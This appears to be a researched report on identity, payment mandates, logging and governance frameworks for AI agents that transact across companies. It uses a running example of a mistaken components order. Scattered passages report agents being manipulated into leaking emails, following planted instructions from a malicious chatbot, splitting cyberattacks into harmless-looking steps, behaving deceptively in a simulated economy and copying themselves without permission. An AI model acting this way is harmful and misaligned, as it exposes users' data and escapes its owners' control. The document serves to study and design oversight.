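When the agent contacts a service that demands accountability, it produces a fresh proof that it belongs to a verified person. The service keeps the proof but does not learn the person's name or the reference number. The knowledge needed to identify the owner is split:

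| Organisation | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the person's identity | Any record of the person's agents |
| State Information Center | The reference number, the digital identifier, and the agents' keys and names | The person's identity |
| China Internet Network Information Center | The agents' names and addresses | Any link to a person |
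| The service that the agent contacts | The agent's name and proof of each call | The reference number and the person's identity |

If a hobbyist's agent orders components from a supplier with a fraudulent payment, the supplier has a record of the agent but cannot find out whom to sue. It has to persuade a legal authority to act. The authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to identify the person behind that number. Only the authority ever learns both which number belongs to the agent and who is behind it. The system does not notify the agent's owner.

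Companies go through a different check, against China's register of organisations. Their identities are largely public, so the system would protect a private buyer's anonymity much more than X's or Y's.

Sub-agents that share the first agent's connecting software inherit its private key and its link to the owner. The owner doesn't have to register them, but nobody can tell their signatures apart. If Y's agent had started five workers, Z could prove only that one of the six agents placed the order. That would be enough to hold Y responsible, but not to trace the fault to a particular agent. OpenAI had a similar difficulty in May and June, when many of its runs used the same credential.

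A proof for each call shows that Y's agent contacted Z, but not necessarily that it asked for 5,000 units. To prove what it asked for, the agent would have to sign the contents of the message. He and colleagues say the system can sign messages, but they had not yet confirmed whether it would do so for those within a session. More detailed proofs would also let a service learn more about one agent's behaviour over time.

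Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. Someone who wants to avoid blame can pay a stranger to pass the face scan and then link any number of agents to the stranger's identity. The paper predicts a black market in such identities, like those that other real-name systems have produced, and acknowledges that checking each person only once makes the identities cheaper.

### The privacy objection

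The Chinese state can compel both the ministry and the center, and no technical control would prevent it from identifying the owners of thousands of agents. No oversight body can currently combine the two institutions' separate logs to reconstruct a trace. The center can link all of one person's agents to the same reference number and cut them off at the request of authorised government agencies. He and colleagues had not settled which agencies would be authorised or how an owner could appeal.

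They concede almost all of this. They reply that if nobody could ever trace an agent, its owner would have immunity, so the choice is who may trace agents and under what limits. Under this design, businesses cannot identify anyone, and neither can a hacker or a dishonest official with access to only one of the institutions. An improper trace would require two separate demands, which would leave two records. They also stress that using the system is voluntary under present law.

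There are two main alternatives. In the EU's approach, people hold their own credentials in a digital wallet and choose what to disclose, which protects them better from the state but makes accountability depend on their cooperation. In the other, several parties hold parts of a cryptographic key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate before anyone can identify an owner. He et al. accept that this would resist abuse better, but they chose the weaker separation because the ministry's service already used it and a cryptographic scheme would have required rebuilding that service.

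The reply is convincing about businesses but not about the state. The two records would restrain officials only if an independent body could demand and compare them, and the authors describe such a body as a needed reform. They conclude that the design is defensible only where courts credibly constrain the authorities, but decline to judge whether China's courts do. They may be unable to judge this neutrally. The first author runs a company that co-developed the platform and has a stake in the venture that operates it, and the others work for institutions involved in the system or in checking organisations' identities.

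The same condition limits use across borders. If Z's country has strong courts and the buyer's does not, the authors think Z's country should refuse tracing requests that do not meet its own legal standards. They predict that trade between agents will split along this line. Even without such a refusal, Z could rely on a foreign agent's credential only if the two countries had an agreement, and He and colleagues know of none.

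### Signed payments

Payments are a narrower problem, because the parties mostly need to agree on what someone bought and for how much. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. AP2 records a purchase in signed documents called mandates, and its first version had three kinds.

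When the buyer is present, the buyer's agent puts together an order with the seller's agent. The seller signs the cart, committing to the goods and the price. The buyer then reviews the cart on a trusted device and signs to approve it. This produces a cart mandate, which records both the seller's offer and the buyer's consent. The bank and the card network receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether a person was present. The buyer's signature covers both documents, so nobody can attach an approved payment to a different cart.

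A buyer who will be absent signs an intent mandate beforehand. It describes the purchase in ordinary language and has an expiry time. It can also limit the agent to certain sellers, certain products or refundable goods, or require the buyer to confirm the final cart. Unless that confirmation is required, the agent can buy a matching item without asking again.

Suppose a private customer wants 50 components but mistakenly approves a cart for 500. The cart mandate shows that the customer saw and approved 500, so the seller has a strong defence. If the seller ships 5,000 or charges a different price, the mandate is evidence against the seller. If the customer denies making the purchase, the bank can check whether the customer's key signed the mandate, although a thief may have used the customer's device to sign it.

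An intent mandate settles less. For example, "Buy enough components for my workshop this month, for under $6,000" leaves the agent to decide how many are enough. If it buys 500 at $11 each, it has spent $5,500 and stayed within the budget, but the customer may have wanted only 50. The mandate proves what the customer wrote, but not that the agent interpreted it reasonably. A seller or bank might therefore ask the customer to specify an exact quantity or confirm any large order.

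Mandates also do not determine who ultimately bears the loss, which depends on card-network rules, contracts and liability law. They cover only the purchase, so a mandate may be valid even if the agent leaks the customer's address while shopping.

### Standards for cards and logs

Before one agent can order from another, it has to find that agent. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation two months later, each agent can publish a file called an Agent Card at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's name, provider, skills and accepted login methods. The provider can sign the card so that others can detect changes to it.

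A signed card would make it harder for a stranger to impersonate Z's agent, if Y knows which key belongs to Z. It doesn't prove that the agent is good at the listed skills, or that anyone has authorised a particular sale. Z's card might accurately list selling components as a skill even though Z's manager has forbidden orders above 1,000. Y would need a credential like those in the chain above to know about that limit.

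The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how companies could adapt existing identity standards to agents, including how to delegate authority and link an agent's actions to a person. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so they would bind X, Y and Z only if a regulator or a contract required them.

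Logs need common terms as well. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, has conventions that give standard names to details such as an AI agent's identity, the model it used and the tool it called. Software can also pass a trace number along with each request. If X, Y and Z all kept this number, an investigator could find the three companies' records of the same order without guessing from times and quantities. This would help with the missing links that *Auditable Agents* describes.

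The conventions do not require anyone to sign the logs, so Y could alter its records before handing them over. By default, the conventions also leave out the text of instructions and answers, which may contain private information. An investigator might see that X's agent contacted Y's at 10:02 and that Y's contacted Z's a second later, but not find either number. Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that this omission would make the fault harder to find. X, Y and Z could compromise by storing the full text separately and disclosing it only in a dispute.

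### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can prove who authorised what. It cannot prove that the agent understood the instruction or that anyone foresaw the outcome.

If Y's agent reads a signed request for "500" as 500 boxes of ten, the order is wrong even though every signature is valid. Writing "500 single units" in the credential would prevent this mistake, but only if somebody thought to specify the unit. Companies cannot list every assumption that a human buyer and seller would share.

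An agent can also sign something because someone has fooled it. In the Agents of Chaos study, checking for the owner's signature would probably have stopped the impostor who took over the agent Ash. It would not have stopped Aditya, who got Ash to give away emails without ever claiming to be its owner. Ash had permission to read and send those emails, so its signature on the reply would have been genuine.

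Valid credentials also cannot prevent harm that builds up from permitted steps. If X's manager had signed every weekly increase in the spending limit, a court would know exactly when the manager agreed to each one, but would still have to decide whether the manager should have foreseen their combined effect.

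## Two government-backed frameworks for organisations that run agents

A signed credential can record every increase in X's spending limit, but someone at X still has to decide how high to set the limit, who may raise it and which orders need a person's approval. Singapore's government has published general guidance on such decisions. Australia's industry department commissioned Reid and colleagues to study what goes wrong when agents interact, including agents from different organisations. No company has to follow either document.

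### What Singapore asks of companies

Josephine Teo, who heads Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), announced the guidance in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote it, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The current text, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), covers four parts of running agents, which it calls "dimensions".

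The first is to assess and limit the risks before deployment. A company should ask how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how freely the agent can choose its own steps and whether it connects to outside systems. It should then give the agent only the tools and data that the task requires. IMDA prefers limits built into the system to instructions that an agent may ignore. X should therefore make its software reject orders above 500 units instead of just telling the agent not to place them.

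Dayos, a business software company, applied this kind of assessment to its internal IT requests. Its agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Tying an agent to a supervising agent helps only if someone can trace the supervising agent to a person or department. Nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

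The second dimension is to make people "meaningfully accountable". IMDA suggests how a company might divide the work:

- Leaders decide what agents may be used for and how staff should escalate problems.
- Product teams build, test and monitor the agents.
- Security teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses.
- Users follow the company's policies and report faults.

Agents should need a person's approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. If the reviewer is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. Companies should track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, because a reviewer who approves everything within seconds may not be reading the requests.

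The third dimension covers technical controls, including tests before deployment, a gradual rollout and monitoring afterwards. Under the fourth, companies should tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They should also train staff to keep the skills needed if the agent stops working.

Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. An injured person might still cite the guidance in court as evidence of what a careful company does.

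### Several agents, mostly in one company

IMDA's May revision added a discussion of risks involving multiple agents. A company can lose track of how many agents it has. A customer support agent may offer refunds that a revenue protection agent blocks. If one agent invents an inventory figure, other agents can order far too much. Competing companies' pricing agents may settle on high prices without being told to. IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how far such systems create new kinds of risk.

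IMDA advises organisations to have agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, to limit the memory they share, and to test them together as well as individually. A company that owns all the agents can do this. IMDA acknowledges that testing becomes harder when agents from different companies interact, especially if one company cannot inspect the other's system, but it does not explain how two companies should arrange a joint test.

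The framework includes 14 case studies from companies and public bodies, plus IMDA's own case study of the agent software OpenClaw. None shows agents from two companies doing business with each other, and some describe ways to avoid it. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, by default restricts agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's products. Stability Solutions runs 26 internal agents around the clock, but its employees vet outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them. This is a sensible precaution for a small company, but employees could not vet thousands of messages an hour.

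The case studies are good evidence that organisations can put these measures into practice, but weaker evidence that the measures work. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, and Cyber Sierra reports that its agents cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither company gives the rate of harmful mistakes, and none of the 14 case studies records how often reviewers overruled an agent.

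The most candid reporting comes from tests that Google ran with Singaporean agencies. An agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application did not need. In another test, an agent sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot told it to.

It is also unclear how much the framework changed anyone's behaviour. GovTech, the government's technology agency, began its cautious rollout of coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework launched.

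### Overwhelmed reviewers in one company

The Australian AI Safety Institute released the report by Reid and colleagues as its first publication, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. Reid and colleagues describe possible failures, list controls that might help with each, and identify who could apply them. Who could apply a control depends heavily on the governance tier, meaning how far the agents' owners share common rules. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations and do not tell companies which controls to adopt.

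The simplest case is a company that runs all the agents itself. Suppose the company asks four employees to approve its agents' 10,000 orders a day. They would soon approve orders by reflex.

Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer at each level of risk. If a careful review takes four minutes, one person can complete about 100 in a working day, so the four reviewers can check 400, or 4% of the orders. X would need 100 reviewers to cover them all, so it would probably approve small, reversible orders automatically and send the rest to people. If the queue still exceeded the reviewers' capacity, the system would have to slow down, pause its less important agents or wait for more staff.

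X can test the reviewers by slipping in orders it knows are wrong. Suppose they catch 18 out of 20 with plenty of time, but only 11 under their normal workload. X can then estimate that the workload makes them miss seven more. This is more informative than counting how often reviewers overrule the agent, because a low count might just mean that the agent is good. However, the test covers only mistakes that someone thought to include.

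Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access or reverse its actions. Reid and colleagues would reserve some decisions for people even when an agent could make them, so that reviewers keep their skills.

X can do all this without anyone else's cooperation, and would have little excuse for not doing it. But 96% of the orders would depend on the rules that determine which ones a person sees. If those rules classed an order for 5,000 components as routine, even careful reviewers could not stop it, because they would not see it.

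### An unauthorised purchase in a marketplace

When several companies accept common rules, some remedies are no longer under any one company's control. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that sends an agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace. A manager authorises it to spend up to $20,000, and technical problems stretch the negotiations over several days. The manager then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

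The company could have prevented this by making the agent check its authority again before committing, or by requiring a person to approve large purchases. Terminal 3, a company in IMDA's case studies, uses a check of this kind. Its human resources director sets a spending ceiling before each monthly payroll run, and secure hardware checks every action by the payroll agent against the director's limits.

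After the deal, the company depends on others for a remedy. The seller may have begun shipping the servers or hired a subcontractor. The seller had no way to know about a change inside the buyer's system, so the contract would probably bind the buyer. Reid and colleagues think the practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

The marketplace could do more in advance because it can set rules for every seller, which a single buyer could not do. It could require both agents to confirm the terms in a structured form before either commits, which would give the buyer's manager something to review. It could also impose a cooling-off period before deals become final, with limits on cancellation so that buyers cannot tie up stock while they look for a better price.

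The manager in this example noticed the mistake in time, so speed was not the problem. The manager issued a correction, but it did not reach the agent.

### Unidentified agents on the open internet

Now suppose that X's agent finds a seller on the open internet. The seller's agent takes the payment, delivers nothing and returns the next day under another name. X has a complete record of the conversation but cannot use it to trace anyone who can refund the money.

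Reid and colleagues say this failure occurs because no one has the standing to issue identities to all agents. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents but has little reason to issue them to agents it does not control. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no comparable issuer. Even if many companies adopted a common standard, a dishonest seller could refuse to take part.

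X can give its agents credentials that others can verify, label their web traffic as agent traffic, and exchange warnings with other companies. These steps do more to help others trust X than to help X find the seller.

A widely trusted issuer is still missing. Reid and colleagues compare such an issuer to Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates for secure websites and became almost universal. The comparison is useful for cost and scale. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a website's domain name, so a similar service for agents would not identify anyone who could pay X back.

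They suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to take on the task, which is the closest they come to a policy recommendation, but they add that no such body has done so. China's national identity system, described in the previous section, suggests that a state can fill the role for people and companies within its borders, but the system reduces privacy, and no agreement requires foreign sellers to use it.

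### Old practices and missing infrastructure

Reid and colleagues argue that companies do not need to reinvent management for agents, because organisations have always had to coordinate people who make mistakes. Organisations already limit what each employee can do, prevent one person from both requesting and approving a payment, keep audit trails, and check new suppliers. Companies can extend all these practices to agents.

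This argument is persuasive for much of what can go wrong inside one company. If X's agents all share one login, its auditors do not need a new theory of responsibility to see the problem. But some familiar practices work only because employees differ from one another. Suppose one of X's agents places an order and a second must approve it. If both run on the same model, they may misread "500" in the same way. Using different models should help, but it does not guarantee an independent check. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

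Other remedies depend on infrastructure that no single organisation can build. Apart from identities, Reid and colleagues list several gaps:

- Reputation systems can help a buyer judge an unknown seller, but one agent could create a hundred accounts and praise itself. Preventing this requires reliable identities and cooperation between platforms.
- When a fault spreads through several platforms at once, their operators have no forum for acting together, and it is unclear whether the law would protect them if a halt disrupted someone's business.
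- Monitoring systems that could spot harmful patterns across many companies' agents need data that no company has by itself.
- Companies learn from one another's failures only if they report them, and those that catch a problem internally have a reason to keep it quiet.

Large private networks can build part of this. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac customers authorise agents to make purchases. The seller and the banks can tell that an agent made the payment. But the service required a card network, banks and merchants to work together, and covers only purchases made through it.

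Joint audit records show the same division of labour on a smaller scale. X, Y and Z could each sign the record of what their own agents did, then combine the records in a log that reveals any later change. X can sign its own part immediately, but an investigator cannot reconstruct the full order of events unless Y and Z sign theirs too. A signature stops Y from later denying that it submitted that version of a record, but it does not prove that the record was true.

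Reid and colleagues consulted companies about current practice, but they describe no organisation that has used their framework to choose its controls. Many of their examples are hypothetical, and the real ones mostly show failures. The report is therefore better evidence of where the gaps are than of how well the proposed controls would fill them.

### Counterparties the deployer does not control

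Both documents expect the organisation that runs an agent to answer for it. They differ in how much they offer when another agent causes the trouble:

| The other party | IMDA | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier of the agent or its tools | Agree on duties by contract and ask for disclosure and security features. If these are inadequate, use another product or narrow the task. | The company and its AI vendor count as joint deployers of one agent. |
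| A company under shared rules | No separate set of duties. General advice on contracts, testing and structured messages applies. | Each company controls its own agents. The agreement sets common duties, and shared systems enforce them. |
| A stranger | Restrict access, allow only trusted servers and require approval for risky actions. | Assume the stranger may be hostile, limit what the agent can lose, and help to build shared identity systems. |

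IMDA describes the parties involved, from the companies that develop models to the people who use the finished agent, but leaves out the agent on the other side of a deal. X could treat Y as an outside supplier and negotiate a contract, but X did not choose Z and may not know that Z exists. IMDA would still hold X accountable for its own agent, which is reasonable but does not help X control what happens between Y and Z.

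Reid and colleagues are more useful here because they separate what each company can do alone from what requires cooperation. Y could cap the value of its agent's deals with strangers. Z could refuse an unusually large order until it had checked who authorised it. If neither had a trustworthy way to identify the other's agent, they would need someone else to provide one.

This identifies who could have prevented the order. Reid and colleagues leave the question of who must pay for the surplus components to lawyers and regulators. They suggest that companies assign responsibility in advance to a system owner or an approving manager, so that accountability does not depend on finding one decisive mistake afterwards. This is close to Thompson's proposal for appointed monitors. Assigning responsibility this way would work within Y, but X cannot appoint anyone at Y, and a manager who answers to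 Y's board does not automatically owe Z anything.

*When AI agents interact*, from the Australian government's National AI Centre, condenses the advice on anonymous parties for smaller organisations. It tells them to assume that such a party might attack or manipulate their agent, to limit what the agent can reach, and to use agreed standards for connecting. The centre also promises further guidance on agents.

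### Europe's code for model providers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for companies that provide AI models, not companies like X that use agents. It is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, August 2025) describes the code as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks inherent in interactions between agents. According to the paper, the code also clarifies providers' duty to reduce these risks throughout an AI system's life.

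Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, who work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, see the code as a promising start but only part of what is needed. They point to research in which agents that had seemed safe individually carried out cyberattacks by dividing them into harmless-looking tasks. They also want registries of AI models, central incident reporting and unique IDs for AI systems, much as ships broadcast their identity and position. European standards bodies are due to replace the code with formal standards by 2027.

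Providers can fix some problems that X, Y and Z cannot, such as agents' tendency to assume that somebody has authorised a request. X can add a warning to its agent's instructions, but only the provider can change the model's training. A provider could also test pairs of agents for this tendency before release, as *Delegated Misalignment* did. But it could not test every combination its customers might create, and it would not know that Y had set no order limit for its agent.

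## Proposals for institutions that act as fast as the agents

Software between Y's agent and Z's could hold each order until it had checked the order against a limit Y had written down. Several proposals build on this idea. If harm comes before any person can review an action, some checks have to run automatically while the agents act. People write the rules beforehand and hear appeals afterward.

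Trading halts are a precedent, but they respond to a price. The newer proposals instead compare each action with a written permission.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that today's technical standards can show that an agent is allowed to connect to a system, but not whose legal authority it is using or who pays if something goes wrong.

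Under AULA, an owner first enters the agent on an independent register, which a government would run or accredit. The entry links the agent to an identified person or company. The public part of the entry contains no names and shows only that someone is accountable for the agent and that its authority is still valid. The registrar knows who is accountable, and a trading partner can find out from the credentials the agent presents. Any company may then refuse to deal with unregistered agents, much as a bank refuses to open an account for a customer without identification.

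The owner also writes a mandate for the agent, partly in ordinary language and partly in code. Companies that trade with each other can sign a joint contract in the same form. Before the agent takes any action with legal consequences, software called the legal interlock checks the action against these documents. It can allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to the system that holds the agent's current legal status.

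Code can accompany a written instruction without translating it. Blycha and colleagues imagine an instruction to act "as a good agent", paired with a coded rule that the agent must call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and buy none if nobody answers. Nobody then has to attempt the hopeless task of turning good faith into code. But an agent could follow the code perfectly and still be a bad agent, so the parties can also appoint a person or an AI model to judge each action against the written instruction.

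The interlock records the agent's identity, the version of the rule it applied, its answer, the time and a digital fingerprint of the message. The message itself stays with the companies unless they agree otherwise. Each company signs its own record, and software later compares the two.

For risky actions, the companies can require agreement beforehand. Each company's interlock then holds part of a credential and releases that part only if it allows the action. Blycha and colleagues cite a bronze tiger from the ancient Chinese state of Qin as a precedent. A commander could not mobilise fifty or more armoured troops until his half of the tiger matched the ruler's, except when beacon fires signalled an emergency.

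An owner can halt an agent by revoking its authority, and a contract can list events that trigger revocation automatically. Revocation also ends the authority of every agent that received its powers from the first one, though a partner that hasn't yet been notified may keep accepting those agents until their credentials expire. An owner who wants to challenge a decision can use the contract's dispute process or go to court.

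### The order for 5,000 components under AULA

If Y's agent were buying on X's behalf, signed credentials would already let Z refuse the order. AULA adds more when Y buys in its own name.

Suppose Y's mandate lets its agent order up to 1,000 units, so the order for 5,000 exceeds the limit. Blycha and colleagues are inconsistent about what should happen next. In one example the interlock refuses an action outside the mandate, but elsewhere they say such an action should go to a person rather than be denied automatically. Escalation seems better here, because Y may have pooled ten customers' requests. A manager at Y would see the proposed order and the chain of authority behind it, and could ask why 500 had become 5,000.

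If Y had set the limit at 6,000, its interlock would approve the order at once. A joint contract might still catch the mistake. X, Y and Z could agree that all quantities are in single units, and that any order above 1,000 placed to fill X's request needs approval from X's interlock as well as Z's. X's interlock would then withhold its part of the credential.

However, X has never dealt with Z, and Y's agent may have found Z's agent a second earlier. Z could learn which company was behind Y's agent, which it would not know on the open internet today. But without a joint contract, the only limits would be those Y and Z had each set for themselves.

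The software that compares records could also look for steps that are each permitted but together break the rules, such as a request that grows tenfold on its way to the supplier. It can do this only if the companies give it access to the quantities, which full encryption would hide.

Once Z has shipped the components, a joint contract can settle who pays for the surplus, but not the injured courier's claim, which Blycha and colleagues leave to ordinary law. They call the relationship between that law and their contracts the most significant legal question they leave open.

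### What it would do about known failures

Blycha and colleagues state what AULA would do about each failure that Reid and colleagues identified in the Gradient report. Their answers apply only when the agents involved are registered.

| Failure | Effect that Blycha and colleagues expect |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell whose agent acted | Prevented |
| An agent gets another to do what it may not do itself | Prevented, if the software that starts sub-agents takes part |
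| Reviewers get more requests than they can handle | Limited, because the mandate sets how many reach a person |
| No single step caused the harm | Not resolved, but a responsible person answers for it |
| Companies' agents misunderstand each other | Prevented where both sides must approve the action, and otherwise limited |
| People cannot follow the agents' reasoning | Reasoning unaffected, actions limited |
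| An agent copies itself without permission | Registered businesses refuse the copies, which remain free elsewhere |

The first answer is convincing, since registration exists to link agents to owners. The answer on misunderstandings is too strong, because both interlocks would allow a misread order that was within both companies' limits. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that "prevented" is a claim about the design, which still needs a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks.

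If X's mandate escalated only 1% of its orders, one careful reviewer could check every escalated order. If too many orders are escalated, the mandate can reduce the agent's powers or require a second approver. These measures can't make a reviewer think before clicking "approve", as Blycha and colleagues admit, but the record will at least show who clicked.

The proposals also rely on several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. If three checks each miss one bad order in ten, and they fail independently, only one bad order in a thousand gets past all three. If all three misread the same orders, one in ten still gets through. AULA therefore spreads its checks across different models, methods and companies, which should help but cannot guarantee that they fail independently.

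### Separate branches for agents

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) criticizes the many systems in which one agent plans a task, carries it out and judges whether it has done well. Ruan calls this a "Logic Monopoly" and wants to divide the work as a constitution divides a government's powers.

A legislative branch sets general rules and the limits of each task, and stores them in programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep so that nobody can quietly change it. An executive branch does the work inside protected hardware that can prove which program it ran. An adjudicating branch checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. It passes disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised autonomous organisation whose members make decisions through blockchain software. Agents that break the rules can lose a deposit or stop receiving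 payments.

For the components order, the legislative branch would record that X wanted 500 single units. Y's agent would prepare the order, and a separate agent would compare it with the record before Z saw it. This check would catch an error introduced while Y's agent was working, but not a mistake in the recorded task.

Ruan's evidence comes from other people's studies. In Agents of Chaos, strangers talked agents into leaking emails and wiping software. In a benchmark that tested attacks on agents across ten scenarios, those that mixed several methods succeeded 84.3% of the time on average. In a simulated economy called La Serenissima, 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, and the deceptive agents gained wealth 234% faster than honest ones.

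These studies are good evidence that agents need supervision, but they don't show that dividing the work would provide it. Testing that would require running the same agents with and without an independent judge. Some of the attacks suggest that a judge could help. When Ash asked Natalie to approve the reset of its email, a separate agent that knew Chris was the owner might have noticed that the wrong person was giving permission.

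### ETHOS and agents as legal entities

*Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) proposes ETHOS, a worldwide register of agents on a blockchain. Software would keep reassessing each agent's risk based on how autonomous it is, how complex its decisions are, how well it can adapt and how it affects society. Decentralised organisations would vote on the risk thresholds and ethical guidelines, and approve high-risk agents.

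*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) explains that ETHOS has four risk classes, from minimal to unacceptable, with different duties for each. ETHOS would also let an AI system become a legal entity with limited liability, backed by compulsory insurance. This extends the idea of "electronic personhood", which the European Parliament once debated and legal scholars still dispute.

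Insurance partly addresses the objection that an agent has no money to pay damages. If Y's agent were a legal entity with $60,000 of insurance, the courier could recover $60,000 of the $100,000 in damages even if Y were bankrupt. But if Y were solvent, limited liability could leave the courier $40,000 short while Y kept the agent's profits. The courier would be better off with a claim against Y, backed by insurance.

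Other registration schemes give agents a legal status without going so far. Kevin Werbach, whose work Blycha and colleagues discuss, proposes three levels of registration. Basic registration gives the agent an identifier. Standard registration records its function, its permissions and the company responsible for it, and gives that company some legal protection to encourage it to register. Full registration adds a bond that can pay for harm. AULA keeps every duty with a person or company, and an agent with no clear owner cannot register.

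### What an insurer would need to know

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. Blycha and colleagues write that underwriters of AI liability cover may demand an independent evaluation of the agent and a written mandate before insuring it. They also expect some insurers to turn away companies that cannot show who is responsible for their agents.

These demands make sense because an insurer has to estimate how often an agent will cause a loss and how large it will be. Suppose one in 100,000 of X's orders goes wrong and costs $20,000. At 10,000 orders a day, the expected loss is $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. If an order limit halved the errors, the expected loss would fall by $365,000 a year, and the insurer could pass part of that saving on to X through a lower premium.

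Agents are awkward to insure because many of them can make the same mistake at once. Drivers rarely all crash on the same day, but a thousand of an insurer's clients may use the same model. If an update made that model confuse boxes with single units, and each company lost $20,000, the insurer would face $20 million in claims at once.

An insurer might also exclude actions outside the mandate. The policy would then cover an order of 5,000 under Y's generous limit of 6,000. It would not cover Y if an attacker tricked the agent into exceeding the limit, which is when Y would most want the cover. If the law made insurance compulsory to protect victims, it would have to forbid that exclusion, or at least require the insurer to pay the victim first and dispute coverage with Y later.

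### Who corrects a wrongful halt

Suppose Y's order for 5,000 units is legitimate, but on a Friday evening an automatic check treats it as a breach and revokes the agent's authority. Y's other agents that depend on that agent stop too, and ten customers run out of parts over the weekend.

Under AULA, Y could have negotiated a notice period, or a rule that reduces the agent's powers instead of ending them. Blycha and colleagues recognise that a wrongful restriction can put an owner in breach of contract. They would let a machine-learning component restrict an agent or require further approval, but never permit what the rules forbid. The owner and its trading partner would agree on how far the component could go, and a responsible person could reverse its decisions. This division of power is sensible, but that person could reverse a decision on Friday evening only if they were on duty. Blycha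 and colleagues do not set out procedures for reinstating an agent or repairing the harm, which they leave to a later paper.

Ruan's Judicial DAO would face the same urgency, and a wrongly punished owner may already have lost a deposit. Ruan concedes that more theory is needed on when everyone involved would accept such an organisation's decisions as legitimate. In ETHOS, an agent's risk class depends on facts that outside data services feed into the blockchain. If one of these services supplied a false report about Y's agent, the organisations could vote to change the risk thresholds, but that would not correct the report.

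### Reasons to join, and borders

The three proposals also give owners different reasons to take part:

| | AULA | Ruan | ETHOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Owners and trading partners, under national law | A legislative branch, separate from the agents that do the work | Decentralised organisations, by vote |
| Why an owner would join | Others refuse unregistered agents | Careful owners no longer lose business to careless ones | Limited liability |
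| Across borders | National registers that can read one another's records | A public blockchain that links organisations | One global register |

The incentive to register agents under AULA has already begun to appear. Blycha and colleagues report that banks are blocking outside agents from customer accounts, partly because no agreed standard shows what a customer has authorised. A company whose agent needs access to a bank account might therefore gladly register the agent. Blycha and colleagues add that registration could help a company count its AI systems as assets and help its directors prove they took care.

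Early members would gain less because fewer of their trading partners would be registered. If 30% of companies registered and all companies picked trading partners at random, both sides would be registered in only 9% of deals. Blycha and colleagues accept that the benefit grows with the share of agents on the register, and want governments to make registration a condition of economic activity. Ruan's promise to careful owners has the same weakness, because a careless competitor can choose not to join.

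Governments have taken only small steps. The EU requires providers to register high-risk AI systems, but the register does not record what the systems do afterwards. Estonia is testing identity codes for AI, and Singapore is considering whether it needs a national register of agents.

Across borders, Z could check a foreign agent's entry under AULA if it trusted the foreign register's public key. That trust would be misplaced if the register accepted anyone who paid. X and Z would also have to choose whose system decides the cases that their interlocks forward, and Blycha and colleagues have not settled how to keep that choice neutral. A global blockchain avoids the choice between national registers and can shut Y's agent out of the network, but it cannot make a bank in Z's country return the money.

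### Whether people could follow the enforcers

AULA has ten main components, and Blycha and colleagues warn that they are hard to understand on a first reading. Ruan's design generates more than sixty specialised institutions. If an interlock blocked X's order, the purchasing manager might have to consult the mandate, a joint contract and several laws, each in the version that applied at that second. Institutions this complex could become another system that people are supposed to oversee but cannot follow.

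Blycha and colleagues have a partial reply. A rule written as code always gives the same answer to the same input, so an auditor can run it again and see why it blocked an action. The interlock checks only the proposed action, so it works whether or not the agent's reasoning was honest or legible. This approach works well for a limit of 500 units, but less well when an AI model has to classify an offer as misleading or not, because the record shows which model was used but may not explain its result.

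Attackers can also target the enforcer itself. Blycha and colleagues cite tests of a layer that enforces rules on AI models and treated every source on its approved list as authoritative. Until the researchers added further checks, a system with the layer was easier to manipulate through instructions planted in those sources than a system without it.

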